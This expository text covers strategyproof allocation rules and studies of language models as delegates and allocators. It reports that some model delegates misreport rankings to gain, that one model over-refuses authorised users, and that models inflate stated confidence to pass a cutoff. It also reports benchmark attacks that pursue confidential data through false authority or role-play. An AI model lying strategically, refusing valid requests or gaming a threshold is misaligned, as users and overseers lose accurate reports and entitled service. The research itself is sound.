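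Some misreporting may be reasonable. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) points out that deferred acceptance is not strategyproof when lists are limited in length. People may also dislike disappointment enough to avoid ranking a long shot first, a possibility that *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) explores. To look for a related effect, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked half of their participants which programme they expected to match with and reminded them of it before they submitted a ranking, but the reminder made no difference.

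Good advice seems to help people rank honestly. Medical students who had taken advice from the match's own website were about ten percentage points more likely to do so, with other factors held constant, while advice from fellow students made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but in a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019), participants ranked honestly more often under deferred acceptance when they learned which strategy was best for them, whether or not they also learned how the rule worked.

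Families who wrongly believe they can gain by misreporting can still hurt themselves under a strategyproof rule, which weakens one of the arguments that persuaded Boston to change its system. In the medical students' task, those with higher scores on a reasoning test were more often honest, and women were eight percentage points more likely than men to misreport.

### Making the safety of honesty obvious

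In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, *obvious strategyproofness*, which requires that a participant be able to see that honesty is safe without working through everything the others might do. His main example compares two auctions that have the same result when everyone is honest.

Suppose a department values an hour of machine time at $30. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, its best bid is $30. If the highest rival bid is $20, the department wins and pays $20, as it would with any bid above $20. If the highest rival bid is $35, it loses, and it could win only by paying more than the hour is worth. But to see this, the department has to compare its bids separately for each possible rival bid. An honest bid might gain it nothing, while a bid of $40 might gain it $30 if nobody else bids. Someone who compares the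 worst result of honesty with the best result of overbidding will think overbidding could gain them more.

In a clock auction, the price rises and each bidder says only whether she is staying in. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which her final rival dropped out. If the department leaves at $20, it is sure to get nothing, but if it stays and plans to leave at $30, it may gain and can't do worse than nothing. Once the price reaches $30, it can't gain by staying. The right choice is therefore clear at every step, whatever the other bidders do.

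Let u(H, o) be what a participant gets from acting honestly from some point on when the others do o, and u(L, o) what she gets from a deviation. Strategyproofness requires

u(H, o) ≥ u(L, o) for every o.

Obvious strategyproofness requires, at every point where the two first differ,

the lowest value of u(H, o) ≥ the highest value of u(L, o),

where the others' behaviour may differ between the two sides.

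Serial dictatorship meets this standard if people choose in turn from what is left, since each person then takes the slot she likes best. It fails if they submit complete rankings in advance, although both versions give the same allocation. Depending on what the people ahead of her choose, someone third in the order might get her last choice with an honest ranking or her first choice with a partly false one.

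People bid better in clock auctions, but Li's standard may not fully explain why. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested the features of these auctions separately and found that watching the price rise and learning when others drop out both help. Bidding step by step had no significant effect of its own.

### Why deferred acceptance is rarely obvious

Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that, in general, no stable rule can be obviously strategyproof. The shared machine illustrates the problem.

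The assistant could replace the rankings with a series of questions. It can safely ask Ana whether the morning is her favourite slot, because she has the highest priority for it. If she says yes, she gets it immediately. If she says no, she is still guaranteed the morning or something better. Ben has the same guarantee for the afternoon and the night. But Ana wants the afternoon and Ben wants the morning, so both answer no to every such question. Chloe does not have the highest priority for any slot, so the assistant can't promise her anything.

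The assistant now has to ask something riskier. Whoever it asks, the best result of some lie beats the worst result of honesty.

| Person asked | Worst result of honesty | A possible lie | Best result of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | morning | ranking the night second | afternoon |
| Ben | afternoon | ranking the night second | morning |
| Chloe | night | ranking the afternoon first | afternoon |

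None of these lies helps the person who tells it once the other two reports are fixed. If Ben lies, he gets the morning only if Chloe isn't competing for it, and in that case he would also have got it by being honest. But he has to reason about Chloe to see this, and Li's standard is meant to spare him that reasoning.

Ranking Chloe last for the morning would solve this by removing the cycle from the priorities. Ana and Ben could then take each other's guaranteed slots. In general, an obvious version is possible whenever the priorities have no cycles. Few sets of priority orders are free of cycles, so most operators who want stability have to rely on participants understanding or trusting the rule.

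### Delegates in a small market

A language model that submits a ranking for a user might understand the allocation rule better than the user does. Yukihiro Hoshino, Ayato Kitadai and Nariaki Nishino tested this in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*. Each of their markets had five places and five applicants, with a language model acting for each applicant. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places, and varied the applicants' preferences across five sets. This gave 30 conditions for each allocation rule, and they ran each condition 100 times.

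In some markets, the models had to negotiate with other copies of the model that represented the employers or schools. They exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or refuse at any point. In the other markets, each applicant's agent submitted one ranking and a standard rule produced the allocation. Every agent had everyone's preferences and priorities, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible.

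Deferred acceptance produced a stable allocation at least 86% of the time in every condition. When the researchers paired negotiating agents at random in each round, the agents reached a stable allocation no more than 60% of the time in any condition. When applicants chose whom to approach, the rate was below 70% in most conditions but 99% or 100% in a few. Delegates that can talk to one another can therefore sometimes reach a stable allocation without a central allocator, but not reliably.

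The agents reported truthfully 99% to 100% of the time under serial dictatorship with a random order, close to 100% in most conditions under deferred acceptance, and far less often under immediate acceptance. Under immediate acceptance, the agents that misreported often did better than they would have if everyone had been honest. So the models, like Boston's parents, could work out how to gain by lying when the rule allowed it.

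Top trading cycles did worse than theory predicts. Honesty is as safe under this rule as under deferred acceptance, but Gemini's agents typically ranked honestly only 70% to 90% of the time. They were more honest under Kesten's rule, the version of deferred acceptance with waived priorities, even though that rule is not strategyproof. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Misreports also made top trading cycles less efficient. Its allocations are always efficient when everyone is honest, but in some of the job markets fewer than half of them were efficient.

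The most likely explanation is that the models failed to keep track of the trading procedure. The researchers also turned off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment probably understates its ability.

### People and delegates lie in different places

Hoshino and colleagues took three of the five sets of preferences from Cerrone and colleagues' laboratory test of Kesten's rule and reused its instructions for both rules, so we can compare fairly directly how often people and language models ranked honestly. The table gives the rates for the two sets in which lying could lead to a better result under Kesten's rule.

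| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Kesten's rule | about 70% | 87% |

People were more honest under Kesten's rule, which can reward lying, than under the strategyproof rule, possibly because profitable lies are hard to find under Kesten's rule. Someone who knows her own result but not the others' preferences can never be certain that a lie would have served her better. The models were more honest under the strategyproof rule. They also often failed to find profitable lies under Kesten's rule, and many of those that misreported under it ended up worse off.

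Based on these results, a school system whose applicants fill in their own forms might get both more honest rankings and a more efficient allocation from Kesten's rule. If most applicants start using AI delegates, that advantage could disappear, and better delegates might also learn which false rankings benefit their applicants. A formal guarantee of strategyproofness would then matter more than it does now.

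Even when each delegate is usually honest, many markets can have at least one false report. If each of five delegates is honest 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are honest in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of markets. With 20 delegates, all are honest in only 36%. Deferred acceptance was stable more often than this because many misreports don't affect the outcome, as in Australia.

There is also some doubt about what the models understood. Some named the rule or mentioned that it has a dominant strategy, though the instructions did neither. Their training data presumably covered deferred acceptance, so they might do worse with a rule that nobody has written about. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the researchers described the same problem as a job market.

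The experiment also gave each model its user's exact ranking. A real delegate has to learn the ranking from its user, who may already have left out options she thinks she has no chance of getting. If the delegate submits her list as given, it passes on her mistake. It would serve her better by asking whether she would take a missing option if offered it.

### A reassuring sentence and a harmful hint

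Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether presenting the rules better makes delegates more honest. They used four fairly old models that still made enough mistakes to study: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024, and Gemma 3 27B, from early 2025.

The first experiments used Li's two auctions, with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. All four models bid too little in the sealed auction, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too much. The clock auction brought every model's average closer to truthful bidding.

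| Average bid minus true value | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

For deferred acceptance, Zhu and colleagues used four students, four schools with one place each, and priority orders without cycles, so that the mechanism would have an obvious version. In that version, the allocator asks students one at a time whether a school is their favourite among those left. Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes, Gemma got 3 of 210 decisions wrong, and Claude got 16 of 194 wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with errors in complete rankings, because answering one question wrongly is a different kind of error from putting two schools in the wrong order. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the obvious version of deferred acceptance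 makes delegates more honest.

The clearest results came from adding a few sentences to the instructions while the models still submitted complete rankings. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of school pairs that each model ranked in the wrong order and averaged it over the four models.

| Text added to the rules | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Rejections are safe | 0.2% |
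| A description of what follows each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| Think one step ahead | 7.8% |
| Think two steps ahead | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others will do | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others think you will do | 9.1% |

The most successful text was two sentences long. It began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explained that a student's ranking determines the order in which schools consider the student, not whether they do. Boston's parents would have needed to hear this after the city changed its rule, because it had been false under the old one.

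The prompts to think ahead asked a model what it would do after a rejection and whether this should affect its ranking. It shouldn't, but the question seems to have implied that it should. Looking one step ahead raised error mainly for GPT-4o, from 1.0% to 4.8%, and for Gemma, from 2.6% to 12.7%. Users who tell a delegate to "think strategically" about a school application could cause similar errors.

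### Stronger models and their explanations

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but report results only for the auctions. With the ordinary instructions, these models' bids differed from their true values by an average of three cents, so the helpful prompts could improve them very little.

However, two of the models were misled by one change of wording, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, similar to the menu descriptions that Gonczarowski and colleagues had proposed for people. Claude Sonnet 5, which had been bidding exactly its value, now missed it by an average of $8.70. It had often correctly worked out the best strategy for a different auction, in which the winner pays her own bid and three bidders should each offer two thirds of their value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24,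 while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. An operator who rewrites the rules to make them clearer should therefore test the new text on the models her users have.

In the older models, the delegates' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. A short statement of why honest bidding is safe reduced the average error in the sealed auction from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 explanations that followed repeated the point. When another prompt asked the models to consider the worst case, the share of explanations that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed.

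A better test is to give the delegate an invented user with a known ranking, run it with the instructions it actually uses, and compare the ranking it submits with the known one. This works for any rule under which misreporting can't help the user, because the correct report is then the user's true ranking.

### When the fastest request wins

Many scarce goods are allocated first come, first served. This is a form of serial dictatorship in which arrival time sets the order, so nobody has a reason to lie about which item they prefer. Participants compete on speed instead, and software is much faster than people.

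Suppose someone cancels a slot on the shared machine at a random moment. Ana's agent checks the booking page every a seconds and Ben checks it every b seconds, where b is at least as large as a. If their timing is unrelated, then

the chance that Ben sees the slot first = a / 2b.

If both check once an hour, Ben's chance of getting the booking is one half. If Ana's agent checks every second and Ben still checks once an hour, his chance falls to 1 in 7,200. If Ben then uses an equally fast agent, his chance returns to one half, but the booking page handles 7,200 checks an hour instead of two, and neither is better off than when both checked hourly.

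People who can book quickly can also sell their bookings to others. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Rustamdjan Hakimov, Christian-Philipp Heller, Dorothea Kübler and Morimitsu Kurino, 2021) studies this problem. Public offices in many countries give out free appointments for visas, passports and driving licences online, and scalpers book them and resell them. Putting a name on each booking doesn't stop this, because a scalper can book under an invented name, find a buyer, cancel, and rebook the slot under the buyer's name before anybody else notices that it is free.

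Their remedy is to collect requests in batches. The office accepts applications over a fixed period and then allocates the slots by lottery. A scalper can still enter invented names. If 100 real people apply for ten appointments and he adds 100 false names, he can expect to win five of them. But he can't pass them on, because the office puts any slot he cancels into a later batch, where his client has no better chance than anyone else. In theory this makes scalping unprofitable when appointments are scarce. In laboratory experiments by Hakimov and colleagues, scalpers made money under first come, first served and stayed out of the batch system.

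Applications under false names can still waste appointments, so the office needs to check identities and accept only one application per person. These checks matter more once an agent can fill in a thousand forms as easily as one.

Agents can also overwhelm a system without trying to cheat. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated marketplace in which customers look for service providers such as contractors. When every customer had an AI agent to send enquiries, providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same problem could plausibly arise wherever sending requests is free and recipients have limited time to answer. An allocator that cannot charge for requests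 can limit their number instead. Handling requests in a batch does this without putting anyone at a disadvantage, since a second request would not help.

The assistant that runs the shared machine could process a batch without a lottery by accepting rankings until five o'clock each day and then applying deferred acceptance with the published priorities. Ana's agent would then gain nothing by submitting her ranking at one second past midnight. The redesign that researchers proposed for Feeding America works on a similar principle.

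However, a slot that comes free an hour before it starts can't be held until five o'clock. For late cancellations, the assistant could batch requests over a much shorter period, perhaps ten minutes, and notify everyone at the same time. People who are away from their desks would still be less likely to get these slots than people with agents, unless the assistant let them say in advance which late slots they would take.

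## Language models as allocators

In the daily batch, the assistant only collects rankings, and deferred acceptance decides who gets which slot. The operator could instead give a language model everyone's messages and the priorities, and tell it to share out the slots fairly. The model would have to find an allocation that fits the priorities, judge what is fair when the priorities allow more than one allocation, and keep to the priorities when somebody argues. Researchers have tested these abilities separately.

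### Computing a stable allocation

Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, asked seven models to pair off two groups whose members ranked each other, with 10, 20 or 50 people on each side. Across 300 problems, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found a stable pairing 68% of the time. The two models without special training in reasoning almost never did. Larger groups were much harder, and with 50 people a side and random rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8% of cases and the other six models in none.

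Some wrong answers gave one person two partners or left people out. Others paired everybody but left two people who preferred each other to their assigned partners. Sometimes a model returned no answer. The models were no better at repairing faulty pairings. When the strongest ones received a pairing with 50 people on each side and a single fault, they tended to return one with several faults.

Spelling out the steps of deferred acceptance made no real difference, so the models did not fail because they didn't know the procedure. The three strongest models also answered between 96% and 99.7% of simple questions about the rankings correctly. But with 50 people on each side and random rankings, deferred acceptance takes roughly 200 applications. A model that handled each application correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 200 without a mistake only 13% of the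 time.

*Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, based on college admissions, where each college can take several students. It tested six open-weight models on 369 problems with 5 to 20 students. On the problems with 5 or 10 students, under one style of prompt, the reasoning model QwQ 32B produced a stable allocation 91.8% of the time. Four models without reasoning training stayed below 6%.

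QwQ's allocation was the best stable one for the students only 83.0% of the time. In about another 9% of cases, the allocation would have passed a check for justified envy, yet some student got a worse place than deferred acceptance would have given her. This affects honesty as well as welfare, because applicants can gain by lying when a stable rule doesn't pick their best stable allocation, as in the example with Dora and Emil.

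Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b) and found that accuracy still fell quickly as the number of participants grew, even where a solution was certain to exist. They also set problems with ties, where a stricter kind of stability is sometimes impossible. GPT-5.2 was good at recognising the impossible cases with 10 participants, but with 30 it did no better than the other models. When the instructions allowed the models to answer that no solution existed, they began giving that answer for problems that had one.

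All four of these models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. That hardly matters to an operator, because a short program can run deferred acceptance exactly, for three colleagues or for a whole city's pupils, so the model doesn't need to work through it in prose. The operator should supply that program rather than have the model write it. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write their own code for the problems with ties, the programs often tried every possible allocation, and many ran out of time with 50 participants.

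### Judging what is fair

When the priorities allow more than one allocation, the allocator needs a standard of fairness, and the usual standards conflict. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates this with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Their values | What the allocation achieves |
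|---|---|---|---|
| good 1 | good 2 | 45 and 40 | neither envies the other |
| good 3 | good 1 | 35 and 35 | equal values |
| good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | the worse-off person gets as much as possible |
| goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | 80 and 40 | the highest total |

The first two allocations waste a good. *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, a 2025 benchmark in which models choose community projects to fund, compares the models' choices with those of a program that maximises total value. By total value, the allocation in the last row is best.

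Hosseini and Khanna gave ten such problems, taken from an earlier study of human subjects, to four 2024 models, a hundred times each. People often chose the most equal allocation, but the models rarely did unless it was also free of envy. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the fairest allocation from a list instead of composing one, however, they consistently picked the most equal one. When the instructions did not mention fairness, the models favored the highest total. An operator who rewords the task could therefore unintentionally change the principle the model uses to allocate goods.

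*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison with people. It used the answers of 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of a pirate treasure, with ten items and four pirates. It put the same questions to each model in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model. Some questions asked whether the pirate's own share was acceptable. Others asked whether she would keep it or swap with another pirate, and the study counted keeping it as a sign that she thought it fair.

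| Share of divisions judged fair | People | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only her own items | 80% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Sees everyone's items | 86% | 69% | 14% | 19% |
| "Is your share acceptable?" | 73% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| "Keep it or swap?" | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% |
| Agreement with the matched person | – | 67% | 55% | 61% |

Phi-4, a small model, agreed with people most often, and the advanced reasoning models did worse. The large models mostly accepted a division only if they envied nobody, while people were much less strict. Han and colleagues point out that an envy-free allocation of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so a system that insists on one may refuse a compromise that everybody concerned would have accepted. Training two of the models on the human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4, for instance, learned to give the most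 common answer and still couldn't tell fair divisions from unfair ones.

When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A model with the same inclination, if it allocated slots on the shared machine, would presumably let Ana and Ben trade after deferred acceptance had run, which would again reward Ana's lie about mornings.

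No pirate had priority over the others, and none needed or deserved the treasure more. The models in the study also judged their own shares rather than dividing goods among other people. The study therefore shows which standard a model tends to use, but not how it would weigh that standard against a published priority order.

### Keeping to an order of authority

An allocator that serves a team has to remember who asked for what and whose request comes first. Muses-Bench, from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tests this in simulated offices. The version of November 2026 covers 26 models and has three parts:

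- *Conflicting instructions.* Several people send requests at once, each with a stated level of authority. A chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.
- *Access control.* The model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, over up to ten rounds of conversation. Some users have permission to see it. Others try to get it by claiming false authority, applying pressure or playing a role.
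- *Scheduling.* The model has to find a meeting time for people who may reveal their availability only when it asks.

| Score out of 100 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right requests | 89.0 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Carrying them out | 92.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 89.3 |
| Protecting confidential data | 98.1 | 91.1 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Serving authorised users | 92.9 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 60.4 |
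| Scheduling the meeting | 80.1 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 68.5 |

The best models are good at picking out the requests with the highest authority, which amounts to applying a strict priority order. But a newer version is not always better at this. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, while GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have. An operator would have to test the model again each time the supplier updates it.

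Stated authority can also conflict with a model's assumptions about rank. In one variant, Yang and colleagues usually gave the highest authority to a junior employee or an intern and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models tested on it did just as well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. A priority order that put a trainee's urgent job ahead of a director's would face the same difficulty.

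Some models protect confidential data less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Claude Sonnet 5 protected it 99.7% of the time in the first round and 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked anything, but it served authorised users badly, so part of its high score comes from refusing too much, which in an allocator would mean turning down valid claims.

In the scheduling test, the main difficulty was keeping track of several people. When Yang and colleagues let a single organiser answer for everybody, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models tested. This is a reason to give an allocator its information in an orderly form instead of as unsorted messages.

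None of the three tests involves rationing a scarce good under separate priorities for different units, as on the shared machine, so the scores are only a rough guide to how a model would do there.

Instructions that included a verified list of users and their authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts, helped some models and hurt others. They raised the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3 30B by 7.3 points but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 5.8 points.

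Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, take the decision away from the model instead. Their system wraps ordinary code around it:

1. A program looks up each user's permissions and authority before the model sees anything.
2. A second program works out what each user may have and whose goals take precedence.
3. A separate copy of the model writes to each user, and it sees only that user's messages and the instructions from the second program.
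4. A last program searches every reply for confidential material and replaces any reply that contains some with a refusal.

With four models, this system protected the confidential data against every attack in Muses-Bench. It also raised the score for serving authorised users by 28 to 39 points and accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 points. The last program looks for known pieces of text and its guarantee covers only those on its list, so an unanticipated paraphrase could get past it. The third step is more useful to an allocator. Each copy of the model reads only its own user's messages, so Ben can't persuade Chloe's copy to give her a different answer.

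### What a plea can change

A colleague whose authority is fixed can still change the tone of her requests. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour assertive wording when requests conflict, but do not test this. No published experiment appears to have made a request more assertive, emotional or exaggerated while keeping its facts the same, then measured what a model allocates.

The nearest evidence concerns the reasons people give for needing help. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among written appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, varying the cause of the applicant's trouble. On average, people who had lost their income through no fault of their own received $469 more than people who had made a poor choice. Those who had made a poor choice received $691 more than people whose trouble came from something like drinking. A drinker who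 said he was now getting treatment received $795 more than one who didn't. These differences are large, since an equal split among five applicants would give each $2,000.

Lukk notes that people judge welfare claimants in much the same way and leaves open whether a model should copy them. An allocator that can't check the story has a further problem, because anyone can write "I have started treatment" whether or not it is true.

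The names on the appeals appeared to matter much less. When otherwise identical appeals differed only in names that suggested race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between racial groups grew from $36 to $121. A manager who tests her allocator with identical requests under different names may therefore see less disparity than her real users would experience.

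The instructions in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) warn models that a patient's message may sound more urgent than her condition is. Every model received this warning, so the study doesn't measure how tone would have affected their decisions without it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) finds that models' triage decisions did not improve when the models received more information after the patient's opening complaint. If allocators behave the same way, the first line of a request may influence their decisions more than it should.

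AI delegates will probably look for such weaknesses. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models raised their stated confidence by about 22 percentage points when their selection depended on it, and 95.8% of the eligible models crossed the cutoff.

The missing experiment would be easy to run on the shared machine. The operator could write one set of three requests, reword Chloe's to sound calm, insistent or desperate without changing the facts, and run each version a hundred times. If Chloe gets the morning more often when she sounds desperate, her colleagues will eventually learn that sounding desperate helps.

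### The model chooses, or the model translates

A language model can handle free-text requests for slots in two ways. It can read the requests and assign the slots itself, or it can turn each request into a ranking and leave the allocation to a tested program that runs deferred acceptance.

| | Model chooses | Model translates, program allocates |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | only if a program checks every result | guaranteed for the recorded rankings |
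| Safety of honest requests | no guarantee | guaranteed, under the conditions below |
| Same requests on another day | possibly different slots | same slots if the rankings come out the same |
| Main new error | a persuasive message changes the result | the model records a wrong ranking |

Suppose Chloe writes that she has worked three nights this week and can't face another. A model that chooses the allocation itself might give her the morning, Ana the afternoon and Ben the night. Two people get their first choice, and the model can offer a humane reason. But Ben has the highest priority for the afternoon, so he has justified envy of Ana.

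A program could catch this by rejecting any unstable allocation, if someone had recorded the rankings. On the shared machine, only one allocation is stable, so the check would leave the model nothing to choose. A larger group may have several stable allocations, but letting the model pick among them gives claimants a reason to misreport.

No check on results can restore strategyproofness. If a plea can add the morning to the menu of slots Chloe could get, she has a reason to plead whether or not she is tired. The operator could test every case with rankings, but she can't with pleas, because there is no limit to what people might write. If she tried 3,000 random rewordings and none helped its writer, she could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand rewordings of that kind would help. However, her colleagues don't write at random but repeat whatever worked last week.

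When the model only translates, much more survives. Let t(m) be the ranking that it records for message m. Whatever claimant i writes, and whatever the others write,

φᵢ(Pᵢ, t(m₋ᵢ)) ≥ᵢ φᵢ(t(mᵢ), t(m₋ᵢ)).

Because deferred acceptance is strategyproof, she can't do better than to have her true ranking Pᵢ recorded. She therefore has a reason to write clearly and no reason to misrepresent her preferences.

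Strategyproofness holds here only if Chloe's message affects nothing except her own ranking. The priorities therefore have to come from records, and the model has to read each message separately. Suppose it reads them all together, and Chloe adds that Ben told her he would love to work at night. If the model then ranks the night first for Ben, Chloe gets the morning without misstating her own preferences. Giving each user a separate copy of the model, as in Harness-MU, prevents this.

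The remaining weakness is the translation of requests into rankings. Suppose Ana writes only "afternoon, please", but she hates mornings, so her second choice is the night. The model has to guess what to rank second. If it lists the other two slots in clock order, morning and then night, deferred acceptance gives Ana the morning, and both she and Chloe end up with their last choices. With Ana's true ranking, Ana would have had the night, her second choice, and Chloe would have had the morning, her first.

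Models do make such guesses. Hosseini and colleagues asked four models questions that the stated preferences did not settle, and in several settings almost none of the answers acknowledged this. When asked to compare two sets of items, the models nearly always preferred the set with the best single item, even when the other contained twenty items. They seldom said they were assuming this, and telling them not to make assumptions did not reliably help. Letting them write code removed the errors caused by long lists, but every answer to unsettled comparisons of this kind was wrong because the models had written the assumption into the program.

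An explicit option to answer that there wasn't enough information helped more, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it too often. If an assistant can ask Ana, asking an unnecessary question is a much smaller fault than guessing wrong.

A program can't catch the guess by checking that the ranking is complete, since the model has already completed it. The operator could instead require the model to quote the words in the message that support each position. If a position has no supporting words, the program would ask Ana about it before the deadline. The assistant should also send her the ranking it recorded and let her correct it. Chloe, who may lose most from the mistake, can't see it, so the operator also needs to test the translator on invented messages with known rankings. Some of these should be short, clumsy or badly spelled, because otherwise the operator will learn only how well the translator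 interprets messages from people who write well.

### Facts that the rule leaves out

A ranking can't capture everything that matters. Suppose Chloe writes that the machine room's cooling goes off at ten in the evening and the heat will ruin her samples. The model reduces this to the ranking "morning, afternoon, night", and deferred acceptance gives her the night slot, which she can't use. If the model instead records night as unacceptable, she gets nothing and the slot stays empty. A sensible person would find out whether someone could keep the cooling on, or whether Ben's job could run at night without it.

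Yang and colleagues offer weak evidence that strict filtering can lose useful context. They removed every request from users below the highest level of authority before it reached the model. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but lowered Qwen3 30B's by 5.2. They attribute the drop to lost context, but it is small enough to be chance.

The case for letting a model decide outright is strongest when the situation is new and won't come up again. After a flood, with half the equipment ruined and no published priorities that fit, nobody has had time to learn which messages sway the model, and a rule written for ordinary weeks may do harm. The case is weaker for the daily allocation of three slots, because the situation is familiar and people have time to learn what works.

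Models can also use their judgement before any requests arrive. Fauchard and colleagues suggest that models could help people choose a rule that suits their aims, for example by explaining what deferred acceptance gives up compared with top trading cycles. This advice doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the operator fixes the rule before she sees the rankings.

Separating facts about the machine from facts about a person helps during the daily run. A cooling failure at night affects everybody, and the assistant can confirm it from the building's records and change the slot's description before people rank it. If Chloe says that her samples are unusually delicate, she is claiming need, and a model that could act on her claim without the operator would bring back every problem of persuasion. The assistant can instead pass her message, with any evidence it finds, to the operator, who can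 decide before the program runs. Late reviews of exception requests for heart transplants showed that this timing matters.

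## Training one system on reports from people who can exaggerate

Some of the assistant's behaviour has to be the same for everyone, such as how many hours' notice it requires for a cancellation. Suppose five people now use the machine, and the assistant learns from their feedback what this number should be. They would like 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours.

If the assistant averages the honest reports of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours, the setting is 4 hours. But the person who wants 6 can claim to want 16, which raises the average to 6 and gets her what she wants. If the assistant takes the median, which is the middle report, the setting is 4 whether she says 6 or 16. Given the other four reports, she can only move the median between 3 and 4 hours, and an honest report already gets her 4, the closest she can get to 6.

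The others can also exaggerate by claiming to want no notice at all. The average then settles at a point that depends on the highest number the assistant accepts.

| Highest report allowed | Average once everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them | Median of honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 20 hours | 5 | 4 |
| 30 hours | 6 | 4 |

The drawback of the median is that it ignores how far away the other reports are. If three people want no notice and two want 10 hours, the average is 4 hours and the median is 0. The squared distances between the setting and what people want add up to 120 for the average and 200 for the median. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, show that the median's total is never more than twice the smallest possible total, and that no other deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower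 worst-case ratio.

The notice could also depend on the length of the job, say a fixed number of hours plus some minutes for each hour booked. The assistant then has two numbers to fit, and the factor rises from two to three. With d numbers, the factor is d + 1. The rule that achieves this minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, with more weight on people whose jobs would most affect the fitted line. The weights come from the recorded job lengths, so nobody can change them by misreporting a preference. A suitable lottery lowers the factor to 1.5 for one or two fitted numbers if people's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the error, but it doesn't help if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error.

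### What voting theory rules out

The median is safe from exaggeration because each of the five people has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it. Suppose instead that the person who wants 6 hours needs all of that time to set up a replacement job. Any shorter notice is useless to her, so if she can't have 6 hours, she wants the notice period to be as short as possible so that she can cancel late herself. If she honestly reports 6, the median is 4 hours, but if she reports 0, it drops to 3, which she prefers.

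Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that design cannot always remove the incentive to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one outcome for everybody without using chance. If such a rule can produce at least three outcomes, and people may rank them in any order, it is strategyproof only if the same person always gets her favourite of those outcomes.

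Chance helps a little, but Gibbard proved in 1978 that every strategyproof rule that uses it is a lottery over simple rules in which either one person's report determines the result or only two outcomes are possible. For example, the assistant could draw one of the five names and adopt her setting, or draw two settings at random and hold a majority vote between them.

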